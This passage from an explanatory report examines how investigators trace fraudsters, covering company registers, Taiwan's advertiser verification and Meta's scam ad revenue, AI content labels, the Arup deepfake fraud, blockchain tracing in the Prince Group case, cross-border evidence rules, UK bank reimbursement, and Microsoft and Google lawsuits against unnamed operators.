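If a domain belongs to a company, the investigator then has to find out who owns the company. A 2021 US law required most small companies to tell the Treasury who their beneficial owners were, meaning the people who ultimately own or control them. Law enforcement could search these reports, but the public could not. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. The original rule would have covered about 32 million companies, and the new one covers a tiny fraction of that number. The exemption spares millions of honest owners the paperwork, but someone who sets up an American phone company at a virtual office to carry scam calls no longer has to tell the Treasury who owns it.

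Britain has kept its company register public and made it stricter. Companies House, the agency that runs it, used to accept directors' names without checking them. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity, and existing directors had a year to do the same. People who control companies must also prove their identity. Honest directors bear most of the burden. An investigator who looks up a British company should now find a real person more often, but a criminal can still pay someone with a genuine passport to act as director. The transition period ended only in November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the checks have made owners cheaper to find.

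## Advertiser verification, advertisement archives and AI labels

A company register helps only an investigator who already has a company's name. Online advertising could supply one at the start, because a scammer who advertises has to buy the space from a platform such as Facebook or Google, and a seller can ask its customers who they are. Lawmakers have tried several kinds of disclosure for advertisements and AI-made content, and they tell an investigator quite different things:

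| Disclosure | What it reveals | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser verification | Who placed the advertisement and who paid | Whether the named person is a front for someone else |
| Advertisement archive | What people saw, when and how widely | Who was really behind it, unless somebody checked the names |
| AI label | That AI made the content, and sometimes which company's | Who used the tool |

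### What Taiwan requires of platforms

Between late June 2023 and the end of June 2024, Taiwanese police asked platforms to take down more than 130,000 advertisements for investment scams. Similar advertisements kept appearing afterwards, according to the National Police Agency's notice *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告 國內知名人士重複遭冒用* (2024).

Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, passed in July 2024, made the largest platforms responsible for knowing who their advertisers are. It covers Google, Meta, TikTok and the messaging company LINE. *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, sets out the duties. Since 1 January 2025, platforms have had to verify and display the identities of both the person who places an advertisement and the person who funds it. They may display just one name if both people are verified and low-risk. Advertisers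 must also declare any AI-made likeness of a person, and the advertisement must carry a notice.

The Act also gives platforms 24 hours to remove a suspected scam after the police or the digital ministry flag it. The platform must also suspend the account and give the police the advertiser's identity and phone number. It has three days to answer other police requests in a fraud case. A foreign platform without an office in Taiwan must appoint a local representative to receive legal documents, so police don't need a foreign court's help to learn who paid. A platform that ignores these duties can be liable, together with the advertiser, for the victims' losses.

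An advertiser's name is only as useful as the check used to verify it. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' list of acceptable methods, *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容*, lets advertisers apply remotely by sending a copy of an identity document and passing one further test. That test may be a live video call with random questions, which is hard to fake cheaply, or just a one-time code. Someone with a stolen identity card and a phone number rented from a SIM farm might pass the one-time code version, although the Act expects stricter checks on riskier advertisers.

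### What happened to the scam advertisements

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters in late 2025 that stricter rules had cut investment scam advertisements by 96% and advertisements impersonating people by 94% over the previous year. The ministry enforces the law, so it has an interest in showing good results. It had also built an AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platforms and opened a portal for public reports, so verification alone may not explain the declines.

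Meta's own tests come closer to doing so. Reuters obtained internal Meta documents, and its stories appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in Taiwan and in Singapore, which has a similar rule. Meta was resisting such rules elsewhere and so had reasons to want a low figure, but its staff produced this one for internal use. Verification probably accounts for much less of the improvement than the ministry's 96% suggests.

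Figures from other bodies are mixed:

| Measure | Who counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of investment scams on Meta and Google, January to May 2025 against a year earlier | Financial regulator | Up 7.1% |
| Investment fraud cases per day, December 2024 to March 2025 | Government anti-fraud centre | Down 52% |
| Other fraud cases per day, same period | Government anti-fraud centre | Down 20% |
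| Reported online and telephone fraud cases, August 2024 to July 2026 | Police | Down 43% |
| Losses from those cases, same period | Police | Down 71% |

The financial regulator's figure, which 陳 (2025) reported for a Taiwanese financial news site, may have risen because people were looking harder for scams. TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025) reports that daily cases fell from 186 to 90, slightly more than its headline states. Investment fraud depends heavily on advertising, and it fell much faster than other fraud in the months when verification began. This is the best sign that the rule reduced harm as well as the number of visible advertisements. But Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* notes that the Act also put duties on banks, phone companies and online shops, which may explain part of the difference.

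Scammers also changed their methods. Cases involving ordinary online posts and single-page shops rose by 56%, and losses from them rose by 733%, according to the 2026 police figures in King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026). Advertiser verification doesn't apply to ordinary posts because they aren't advertisements. Meta's platforms still featured in 84% of the fraud cases that the interior ministry counted between January and April 2026.

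Scammers also continued to place many advertisements. Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, including about 3.1 million in 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Average monthly removals rose from roughly 355,000 before 2026 to 480,000 in 2026. Better detection could explain the increase.

### Where the blocked advertisements went

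An advertiser on Facebook can choose several countries at once, and Meta's software decides which users see the advertisement. When Taiwan's rule blocked an unverified advertiser there, the software showed the same advertisements more often to people in the other chosen countries. Displacement usually requires some effort from the abuser, but here the platform did it automatically. Meta's staff wrote in March 2025 that revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that harm would be too. Meta recovered much of the lost income this way.

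The 29% fall therefore overstates the worldwide benefit. Reuters doesn't report how much of the harm moved to other countries, so the net effect could range from a modest reduction to almost none. Meta's staff concluded that enforcing a rule in only some countries would mostly move the scams to others.

In November 2025, a Reuters reporter tested advertiser verification by buying advertisements that promised a return of 10% a week. As an unverified advertiser, the reporter could not advertise in Taiwan or Singapore. In the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, the advertisements ran for a week, reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries. Each account cost $30 or less to set up. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) reported in October that advertisements for fake gun permits were reaching millions of people on Meta's platforms. These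 advertisements often used AI-generated material aimed at older people and veterans.

Verification hasn't satisfied Singapore's authorities either. Police reported in February 2024 that more than 90% of social media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. At the end of 2025, the home affairs ministry told Reuters that scammers still used Meta's products more than any others and that the ministry would widen the verification rules.

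Some other countries require checks only on selected advertisers. In India, Meta's requirements apply to advertisements for securities and investments (Meta, 2025, *Verification and transparency requirements for advertisers targeting users in India*). In Thailand, Meta checks advertisers who meet its own risk criteria (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). Partial rules cost less, but a scammer can avoid them by posing as a kind of advertiser that isn't checked.

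### What Meta earned and what checking would cost

Meta's staff projected in late 2024 that 10.1% of the year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. They estimated that scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in $7 billion a year. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure.

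Meta staff estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion. Blocking those who failed could also cost up to 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion on 2024 sales. Meta expected regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion, so on these estimates it was cheaper to keep unverified customers and pay the fines. The documents describe a "reactive only" policy of accepting universal verification where a law required it and resisting such laws elsewhere. The version of the story reprinted in the trade magazine Carrier Management (2025) also describes a plan to ask regulators for more time at each stage. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation and said that verification was "not a silver bullet".

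Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan. The fines Taiwan has imposed are small by comparison. Taipei Times (2025) reports one of NT$15 million (about $500,000) over 23 cases in which Facebook had not disclosed who sponsored an advertisement, and the total for 2025 was about $590,000. But a court can collect fines from Meta because, unlike an anonymous scammer, it has an address and assets.

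Verification looks cheap compared with an investigation. A company that checks advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. At $20 a check, Meta would spend $200 for every scammer it identified if one new advertiser in ten were a scammer and all the documents were genuine. The real share may be higher, since a Meta analysis in 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Compulsory SIM registration requires far more checks for each suspect identified, because hardly anyone who buys a SIM card is a suspect. But Meta would pay for the advertiser checks, and would probably pass the cost on to honest advertisers, while the police and victims would benefit.

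Meta has since moved towards wider checks. PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams* (2026) reports that Meta aims for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. Because the target is a share of revenue, not of advertisers, many small and short-lived accounts could remain unverified.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, and suggested advertiser verification as one remedy. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. On 2024 revenue, that would be $9.9 billion, more than Meta's estimated yearly income from the most suspicious scam advertisements. In *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, Markovic (2026) quotes Stone's reply, "We flat out reject this",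 and his figure of 159 million scam advertisements removed in 2025.

### The customer behind the agency

A verified name may belong to an agent rather than the advertiser. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies. These share their accounts with smaller agencies, which find the advertisers. Consultants Meta hired to study this market reported that buying an account was "trivially easy" and that some advertisers used AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for them.

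Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers, and more than half of its advertisements broke the rules against deceptive practices. Reuters looked up the company in Chinese business records and sent someone to its registered address, on a residential street in a mountain town, but the address did not exist. The records named a majority owner, who also controlled a second company, but that company's office was empty. Reuters had the company's legal name, registration and owner's name but could not find anyone to question.

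Taiwan's law addresses this problem by requiring platforms to verify whoever funds an advertisement, even when an advertising network delivers it. This requirement works best when the funder is in Taiwan. In one case, Meta found that an advertising company in Tainan was publishing large numbers of advertisements that impersonated investment experts, and told the government. Prosecutors then broke up the group. The account in King of Computer Media comes from Meta's announcement and doesn't give the cost or the time taken, so the case can't be compared with those from before the law.

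No published figure seems to show how long police take to correctly identify who is behind a scam advertisement, which is what matters most for attribution. The three-day deadline should make this much faster than a request to a company abroad. But governments and platforms have counted advertisements, accounts and losses, which could all improve without anyone identifying more scammers.

### Public advertisement archives

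The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the archive required by Article 39 covers current advertisements and those from the past year, and that it should help with supervision and research. Each entry includes the advertisement's content, its dates, the number of people reached, the main targeting choices, and the names of those who benefited from it and paid for it.

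Outsiders can search an advertisement archive for related advertisements, as investigators once searched WHOIS for domains with the same registrant. In April 2024 the research group AI Forensics used Meta's archive to trace a pro-Russian propaganda campaign that had reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany. Each advertisement looked minor, but the archive showed the pattern across them, the size of the campaign and how little of it Meta had treated as political. Linking the campaign to particular Russian companies required other evidence.

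Article 39 does not require the platform to check the names, so a scammer can enter an invented one. When a platform removes an advertisement as illegal or against its rules, the archive must also leave out the content and both names, and give the reasons for removal instead. This protects people from seeing the scam again, but it hides evidence about the advertisements that the platform has recognised as abusive. *The EU Digital Services Act* points out that this makes it harder for researchers to study how a platform moderates disinformation.

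Some archives also do not meet legal requirements. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its archive omitted the content of advertisements and the name of the legal entity that paid for them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) concerns researchers' access to public data more generally.

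A platform can also delete the scams that regulators are most likely to find in its archive. When Japan was considering compulsory advertiser verification in 2024, Meta's staff realised that regulators were searching its Ad Library, the company's public archive, to judge how many scams it carried. They identified the celebrity names and keywords that Japanese users searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Documents described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within months the staff were finding almost no scams, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then used the method in other countries.

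Stone replied that the deleted advertisements disappeared from the platforms as well as the archive. This is true, and the deletions protected some users, but searches of the archive no longer gave a fair sample of the platforms' advertisements. If a company has removed the scams that appear under 50 popular keywords, a regulator who searches those keywords and finds no scams learns little about the rest of the platform.

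### What an AI label identifies

China has the most detailed rules on labelling AI content. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible and hidden labels. The hidden label sits in the metadata, the information stored alongside a file's content. It records that AI made the item and includes the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for this label and, if they find it, mark the post as AI-generated for other users.

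The police can use the metadata to identify which company to ask, even though it does not have to name the user. If the company keeps suitable records, the reference number may lead to an account. Chinese law also requires online services to collect users' real identities, so linking the account to a person could take few further steps. Users may ask for a file without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record of who received it for at least six months. The authorities could also use these records to find someone who made a satirical video.

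Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply AI generators to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The mark doesn't have to identify the company or the user. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to give companies with generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. It is too early to judge the results.

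Content Credentials are a voluntary alternative, based on a standard from a coalition whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Software attaches a signed record to a picture, video or sound file, stating which tool made or edited it. Anyone can check whether the record has changed since. As with signed telephone calls, the signature proves who signed the record but doesn't prove that the record is complete. Naming the creator is optional, so a credential from an image generator usually identifies only the generator. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound. It can survive a screenshot, which loses the signed record, but reading it usually requires a detector from the company whose watermark it is.

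### Labels that go missing

Audits have found large gaps in how AI tools mark their output and how platforms label it. A 2025 study by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority had adequate watermarking. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video carrying Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it did so in the description. The same year, the publication Indicator tested several platforms with 516 posts and found that about 30% were correctly labelled. These tests came before the EU duties took effect, and platforms may have improved since. They also used posts whose makers had not tried to remove watermarks or metadata.

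Scammers have good reason to avoid AI labels. Taking a screenshot or saving a file in another format often removes the metadata, and copied text has none. Software on a private computer can generate content without adding a label. The marking requirement in Article 50 of the AI Act applies to open-source generators, but someone who has the code can switch the marking off. Unsigned metadata is also easy to forge, so a false provider code could send investigators to an innocent company.

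Labels can still save work when an abuser uses a commercial service and leaves the label in place. The investigator then knows which company to approach without paying for a technical analysis like the one that identified the voice tool in the fake Biden call. The company may have an email address, a payment record and a history of requests. But labels help mainly against careless abusers, and an investigator cannot conclude anything from a missing label.

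Taiwan's duty to declare AI-made likenesses has the same weakness, since a scammer who uses a fake image of a tycoon in an advertisement will not declare it. The advertiser's account and payment are better leads, because the platform has records of both, regardless of how the image was made.

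## Deepfake payment fraud, the money trail and evidence from abroad

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about $26 million) after a video call with faked colleagues. A payment usually gives investigators a better lead than a message, because the money has to arrive in an account and the bank should know who owns it. The Arup money went to five Hong Kong accounts, but the police there have not announced an arrest.

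### Fifteen transfers to five accounts

The employee worked in the finance department. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that in mid-January he received a message that seemed to come from Arup's chief financial officer in Britain and mentioned a secret transaction. He then joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues appeared.

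The Hong Kong government told legislators in June 2024 that the fraudsters had recorded the conference in advance. A recording can't answer questions, which fits the employee's account in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. He said the finance chief spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and ended it in a hurry. The fraudsters kept up the pretence afterwards through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls.

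The employee made 15 transfers averaging $1.7 million each over about a week. He learned of the fraud only when he raised the matter with head office, Dezeen reports. The police heard about it on 29 January, after the last transfer, according to *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

Nobody has published what the fraud cost to prepare. Even $100,000 spent on the fake video would have been only 0.4% of what the fraudsters received.

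Because the accounts were local, police could get the holders' names without asking a foreign court. The holder of such an account is often a money mule, someone who lends or sells a bank account to criminals. As with the numbers in a SIM farm, the record may be accurate and still not identify the fraudster.

The case was still open in late 2025, with nothing new made public about the attacker, according to University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*. Saunders Law's *Who is liable in a workplace deepfake fraud incident* reports that no arrests had been announced after almost two years. Neither Arup nor the police seems to have announced recovering any of the money. The six arrests that some reports link to this case came from a different one, a loan fraud with stolen identity cards, which Lo describes in *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate*.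 The police may know more than they have said, but publicly the fraud has been traced only as far as the bank accounts.

### Deepfake cases that led to arrests

Hong Kong police have done better in other cases. They received three deepfake fraud cases between January and November 2024 and solved the latest through their own intelligence work, according to the Hong Kong government. In October they raided premises in an industrial building and arrested 27 people. RTHK's *Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance* (2024) reports that the suspects allegedly used AI-made photographs and deepfake technology to start online romances with men in several countries, who lost more than HK$360 million (about $46 million). An operation with 27 people in one building is much easier to find than a few people who made a video and could be anywhere.

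Bank accounts can also lead to arrests quickly. In June 2026, Hong Kong police arrested 69 people about a month after a woman in mainland China reported a romance and investment scam. The Standard's *Joint cross-border operation dismantles $200m investment scam ring, 69 arrested* describes a joint operation with the mainland authorities. It targeted a group that used mule accounts to launder HK$200 million, according to Yu (2026), in *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud*. Tracing the money leads police to the people who handle it, who may not be the people who deceived the victim. The police also have to choose their cases. Hong Kong recorded 20,760 deception cases in the first half of 2025, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, or about 115 a day.

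An American case resembles the Arup fraud more closely. Prosecutors in New York have charged three people with taking about $129 million from companies by impersonating executives and lawyers (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) explains that a fake chief executive rang someone in accounts about a confidential deal, and a fake lawyer then called with the bank details. The second call made the first more believable and discouraged the employee from checking.

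Spanish police arrested two of the suspects in the summer of 2026, and British authorities detained the third in September. Extradition requests are pending, no court has convicted any of them on these charges, and lawyers for one deny the allegations. Several companies lost roughly $4.6 million to $11.5 million each. Fraudsters who repeat a method give investigators several payment trails to compare, whereas the Arup investigators may have had only one. That could partly explain the difference in results.

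### Following coins on a public ledger

Bitcoin transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read, unlike private bank records. American investigators relied heavily on it in their case against Chen Zhi, the founder and chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. In October 2025 prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Chen with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They also sued for 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion, which was already in American custody, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*. Chen denies the charges.

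Prosecutors allege that Prince Group ran at least ten compounds in Cambodia where trafficked workers, under threat of violence, talked strangers into fake investments. Documents that Chen kept describe two facilities where 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts. The alleged frauds depended more on forced labour and bulk accounts than on AI. A deepfake fraudster who takes payment in cryptocurrency leaves the same kind of money trail.

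The public ledger shows the amount and time of each transfer and the addresses involved, but no names. An address works like an account number, and spending from it requires a private key, which works like a password. An investigator starts with the address the victim paid, looks up where the money went next and repeats the search. Each hop needs only a lookup, whereas each hop in a telephone trace needs an answer from a phone company and each hop between banks usually needs a legal order.

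In one trail described in the US Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint In Rem* (2025), a victim in California sent more than $400,000 in cryptocurrency to an unknown address in July and August 2021. The money passed through a second address to a third, which sent over $350,000 to a fourth. Chen's records mention an earlier payment into the fourth address, so prosecutors concluded that he was monitoring it.

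Launderers make the trail longer by splitting a sum among many addresses and then recombining it. The FBI found that coins from a mining pool had passed through 22 addresses before coming back together in one. Miners verify transactions and receive new coins as payment. These coins have no criminal history, so launderers like to mix them with stolen money. Coins from an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for its customers, passed through 27 other addresses and ended up at the same final address. Their timing and amounts closely matched those of the mining income, as if somebody had wanted the two to look alike.

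Investigators can also work out which addresses have the same owner. If one payment draws on several addresses, whoever made it probably had the keys to all of them, although this inference can fail when several people combine their payments to protect their privacy. The FBI linked four addresses to Lubian, a Chinese mining operation, because one carried the note "Lubian.com" on the blockchain and the other three had been used with it in payments. Newly mined coins made up only 30% of what these addresses received, compared with 80% to 90% or more for most mining operations, which suggests that money from elsewhere was going through them.

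### Where the names came from

The ledger did not supply Chen's name. The investigators needed other records to connect addresses to people:

| Link | Evidence | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| One address to the next | Recorded transfers | Anyone |
| Several addresses to one owner | Payments that draw on them together | Anyone |
| An address to a customer | Account records | The exchange |
| The 25 addresses that held the bitcoin to Chen | His lists of addresses and of the phrases that restore their keys | Chen |

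At two American exchanges, the FBI could identify accounts belonging to shell companies and the associate who had opened them. Bank records showed that the associate had told a bank to expect deposits of about $2 million a month for one company, which took in about $28 million in February 2019.

An exchange in China was less useful because it doesn't answer legal requests from American police. The FBI sorted Chen's addresses into 13 groups, and this exchange was a main source of funds for ten of them. It cost investigators nothing to watch coins leave the exchange, but they could not learn whose coins they had been. The final link to Chen came from his private files, and the complaint does not explain how the FBI got them.

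The case took years. Prosecutors date the frauds from about 2015. One network in New York allegedly moved more than $18 million from over 250 victims between May 2021 and August 2022, and the indictment came three years later. Its file number begins with 2024, which is probably when prosecutors opened their file, not when police work began. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the FBI investigated, several offices of the Justice Department prepared the cases, and the Treasury imposed sanctions. Britain's National Crime Agency and Foreign Office and the Isle of Man police also took part. No agency has published the cost. A seizure of $15 billion would justify almost any investigation, but the New York victims lost about $72,000 each on average, and few police forces would start a worldwide inquiry over a single loss of that size.

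### The seized bitcoin

Taking coins requires their private keys, which tracing does not provide. Somebody moved these coins out of Chen's addresses in December 2020, when they were worth about $3.5 billion. Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that they then lay untouched until June 2024. The United States revealed in October 2025 that it had them, but has not said how it got them. A Chinese state agency has accused it of hacking, and Chen's lawyers have asked the court to force an explanation. Former prosecutors reply that disclosure could compromise later investigations. Without an explanation, the size of the seizure is poor evidence that tracing has become cheap, since the coins may have come from a theft or an informant.

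The link between the coins and particular frauds is also disputed. *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, points out that some of the most specific frauds in the complaint took place in 2021 and 2022. The coins were already dormant by then, so they can't include the California victim's money. Prosecutors rely more on the laundering patterns and on a gap in Prince Group's finances. Its legitimate businesses probably earned no more than several hundred million dollars a year, while an executive boasted of making over $30 million a day from fraud and related activities in 2018. This is reasonable evidence that much of Chen's wealth was criminal, but it can't show where an individual victim's savings went.

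That matters because the Justice Department has rejected many victims' claims to the bitcoin, in part because the victims lacked specific evidence connecting their losses to it. ICIJ also found that a photograph in the indictment, supposedly showing Prince Group's violence, had appeared on a Mongolian website in 2020 in a story about an unrelated medical accident. The error is a reason for caution about the parts of the case that others can't check, though it doesn't undermine the blockchain evidence, which is open to independent checking.

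Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026, so American prosecutors have no defendant to try. *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China formally arrested him on 6 July and has since added a charge of intentional injury, which can carry the death penalty. The American suit can continue without him because it is a claim against the property and needs no criminal conviction. MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026) reports that in June the US government asked the judge to make Chen and Prince Group answer written questions. The government already holds the coins, whose value had fallen to about $9 billion by March. If it wins, it will not have to collect payment, whereas Steve Kramer never paid his fine for the Biden robocalls.

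### Asking another country for records

When the records are abroad, police traditionally use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for it. Suppose a British detective wants to know who opened an American email account. The request goes from a British prosecutor to the Home Office, and then to the Office of International Affairs in the US Justice Department. Lawyers there check that it meets American standards and may send it back for more detail. An American prosecutor then asks a judge for an order, and the email company hands over the records, which return by the same route. In the meantime, the detective can ask for the company to preserve the data but can't see it.

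Measured times for this process are old but consistent. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In 2014 the Council of Europe's cybercrime committee found that requests normally took six to 24 months, and that police abandoned many of them, along with the investigations that depended on them.

| Route | Time limit in law | Measured time or use |
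|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Usually none | About 10 months on average (2013); 6 to 24 months normal (2014) |
| European Investigation Order, between most EU countries | 30 days to accept, then 90 to carry out | Varies by country |
| EU production order under the e-Evidence Regulation | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Too new for reliable figures |
| US–UK data access agreement | Set by each order | 20,142 British and 63 American requests by October 2024 |

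The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, removes the need to go through a foreign authority for many requests. A prosecutor in Spain can order a company's representative in Ireland to hand over the data that identifies a user. A judge must approve orders for the content of messages, and the authorities in the company's country then have a chance to object. Companies that ignore an order risk fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover. Companies also do much of the work of producing the data, though they can claim their costs back where national law allows it.

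If an investigator has to make three requests in succession, each depending on the last answer, the total wait is two and a half years at ten months per request, or one month at ten days. But this compares a measured ten months with what is only a ten-day deadline, like the EU's 72-hour rule for domain registrars. Nobody can say how much time the Regulation saves until police have figures on how often companies meet the deadline and how many orders they return as incomplete.

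The Regulation covers email companies, web hosts, domain registrars and the proxy services that hide domain owners, and probably AI companies that store their users' conversations. It does not cover financial services, so a detective who follows stolen money from a French bank to a Lithuanian one still needs the older procedures. The Regulation also doesn't apply to providers that offer no services in the EU, so it would not have helped with the Chinese exchange that ignored the FBI.

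The US–UK agreement took effect in October 2022 and lets each country's authorities send orders straight to companies in the other. The British government had predicted that it would cut a process lasting six months to two years to weeks or days. The request totals in the table come from a November 2024 Justice Department report to Congress. More than 99.8% of the British requests were for live interception of communications, leaving at most about 40 for stored records. British agencies clearly value the agreement, but these totals don't measure response times and give little sign that fraud investigators use it to identify account owners.

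Two treaties would extend faster cooperation beyond these partners. The second protocol to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, lets police ask foreign companies directly for subscriber details and foreign registrars for the names of domain owners. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications, would oblige governments to share electronic evidence about any crime punishable by at least four years in prison. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that some countries impose such sentences for criticising the government or for gay relationships, so the treaty could help them pursue dissidents abroad. Its supporters reply that a government may refuse a request if it suspects persecution for political opinions, religion or sex, or if the conduct is legal in its own country.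 They add that the text forbids using the treaty to suppress human rights. These safeguards should work when a democracy receives the request, but they offer little protection when the receiving government also wants the critic silenced.

### Making banks bear the loss

Most fraud victims never benefit from a request to a foreign government, because no one investigates their case. To help them, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms since 7 October 2024 to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the firm may deduct up to £100. It normally has five working days to pay, but can pause this period while it gathers information. It can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

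The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. If a victim loses £10,000 and the sending bank deducts £100, each bank pays £4,950. Under the earlier voluntary code, the sending bank bore most of the cost, even though the fraudster or mule was the receiving bank's customer. Now a bank whose customer receives 20 such payments loses £99,000. That loss gives the bank a reason to connect the cases, and it has the evidence to do so because it can see all 20 payments in one account. A 2023 law also makes it easier for banks to share information about suspected economic crime.

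The rule would not have helped Arup, because it covers only individuals, charities and very small businesses, and only payments between UK accounts. Arup's loss was also more than 230 times the limit.

Victims have recovered a larger share of their losses under the rule. According to the regulator, firms returned 88% of the money lost in cases covered by the rule in its first nine months. In 2023 they returned about two thirds, although that figure included some cases the present rule doesn't cover. The effect on fraud is less clear. The trade association UK Finance reports that losses to this kind of fraud rose by 12% to £257.5 million in the first half of 2025, compared with a year earlier, while the number of cases fell. Banks had warned that customers who expect a refund would take less care. The fall in cases is evidence against a large effect of that kind, but a single half-year is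 too short a period to be sure.

Banks also complain that they pay for frauds that begin on social media, while the platforms keep the advertising revenue. EU legislators accepted part of this argument in November 2025, when they agreed on rules that require a platform to compensate banks if it leaves fraudulent content online after a warning and a customer loses money as a result.

The British regulator's results cover claims, repayments and processing times, not the number of fraudsters identified, so there is no evidence yet that the rule has led investigators to more of them. Banks can protect themselves more cheaply by refusing a suspicious payment, holding it for up to 72 hours while they make enquiries, or closing the account that received it. Closing a mule's account stops the bank's losses on it, even if nobody finds the person who recruited the mule.

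## Microsoft's and Google's lawsuits against unnamed operators

Microsoft and Google have gone to court to reach the websites and servers behind fraud, which banks have no power over even though they can close a fraudster's account. American courts let a plaintiff sue unidentified people as "John Doe" and use the court's powers to find out who they are. Microsoft brought such a suit in December 2024 against a group that sold access to AI services through stolen credentials, and named four people ten weeks later. Google sued the operators of two phishing kits, Lighthouse in November 2025 and Outsider in June 2026. Disruption followed both suits, but neither seems to have led to anyone being named publicly.

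### The steps of a John Doe suit

Microsoft's case against the operators of Amadey and StealC, two malicious programs that relied on the same servers, shows how such a suit proceeds. The dates come from Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a web page that gives the defendants legal notice.

On 10 June 2026 Microsoft sued five John Does in a federal court in Miami. It asked the judge to keep the case secret temporarily, because operators who hear of a lawsuit can move to new servers before the court acts.

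The judge granted a temporary restraining order the next day, after hearing only from Microsoft. Such an order normally lasts 14 days unless the court extends it. The plaintiff has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. It also helps to show that milder measures have failed. internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* describes a New York case from May 2026 in which this counted in Microsoft's favour. The defendants had allegedly used shell companies and forged identity documents to get certificates that make software look trustworthy, then sold them to people who spread malicious software. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates the previous October, but the operation continued.

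The order works because it also binds the companies that manage the domain names. They must transfer the domains to Microsoft or disable them, whether or not the operator agrees. Microsoft can then direct the traffic to its own servers, which cuts infected computers off from the people who controlled them.

On the same day, the Miami judge allowed expedited discovery, which lets a plaintiff demand records before the defendants have answered the complaint. The plaintiff can subpoena internet providers, hosting companies and domain registrars, as SecurityWeek's *Google Says Chinese 'Lighthouse' Phishing Kit Disrupted Following Lawsuit* explains. These subpoenas are one way to get the domain ownership records that registrars have hidden since 2018. An email address from one company may lead to a payment record at another, so the plaintiff may need several subpoenas in a row, but it doesn't need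 a new lawsuit for each.

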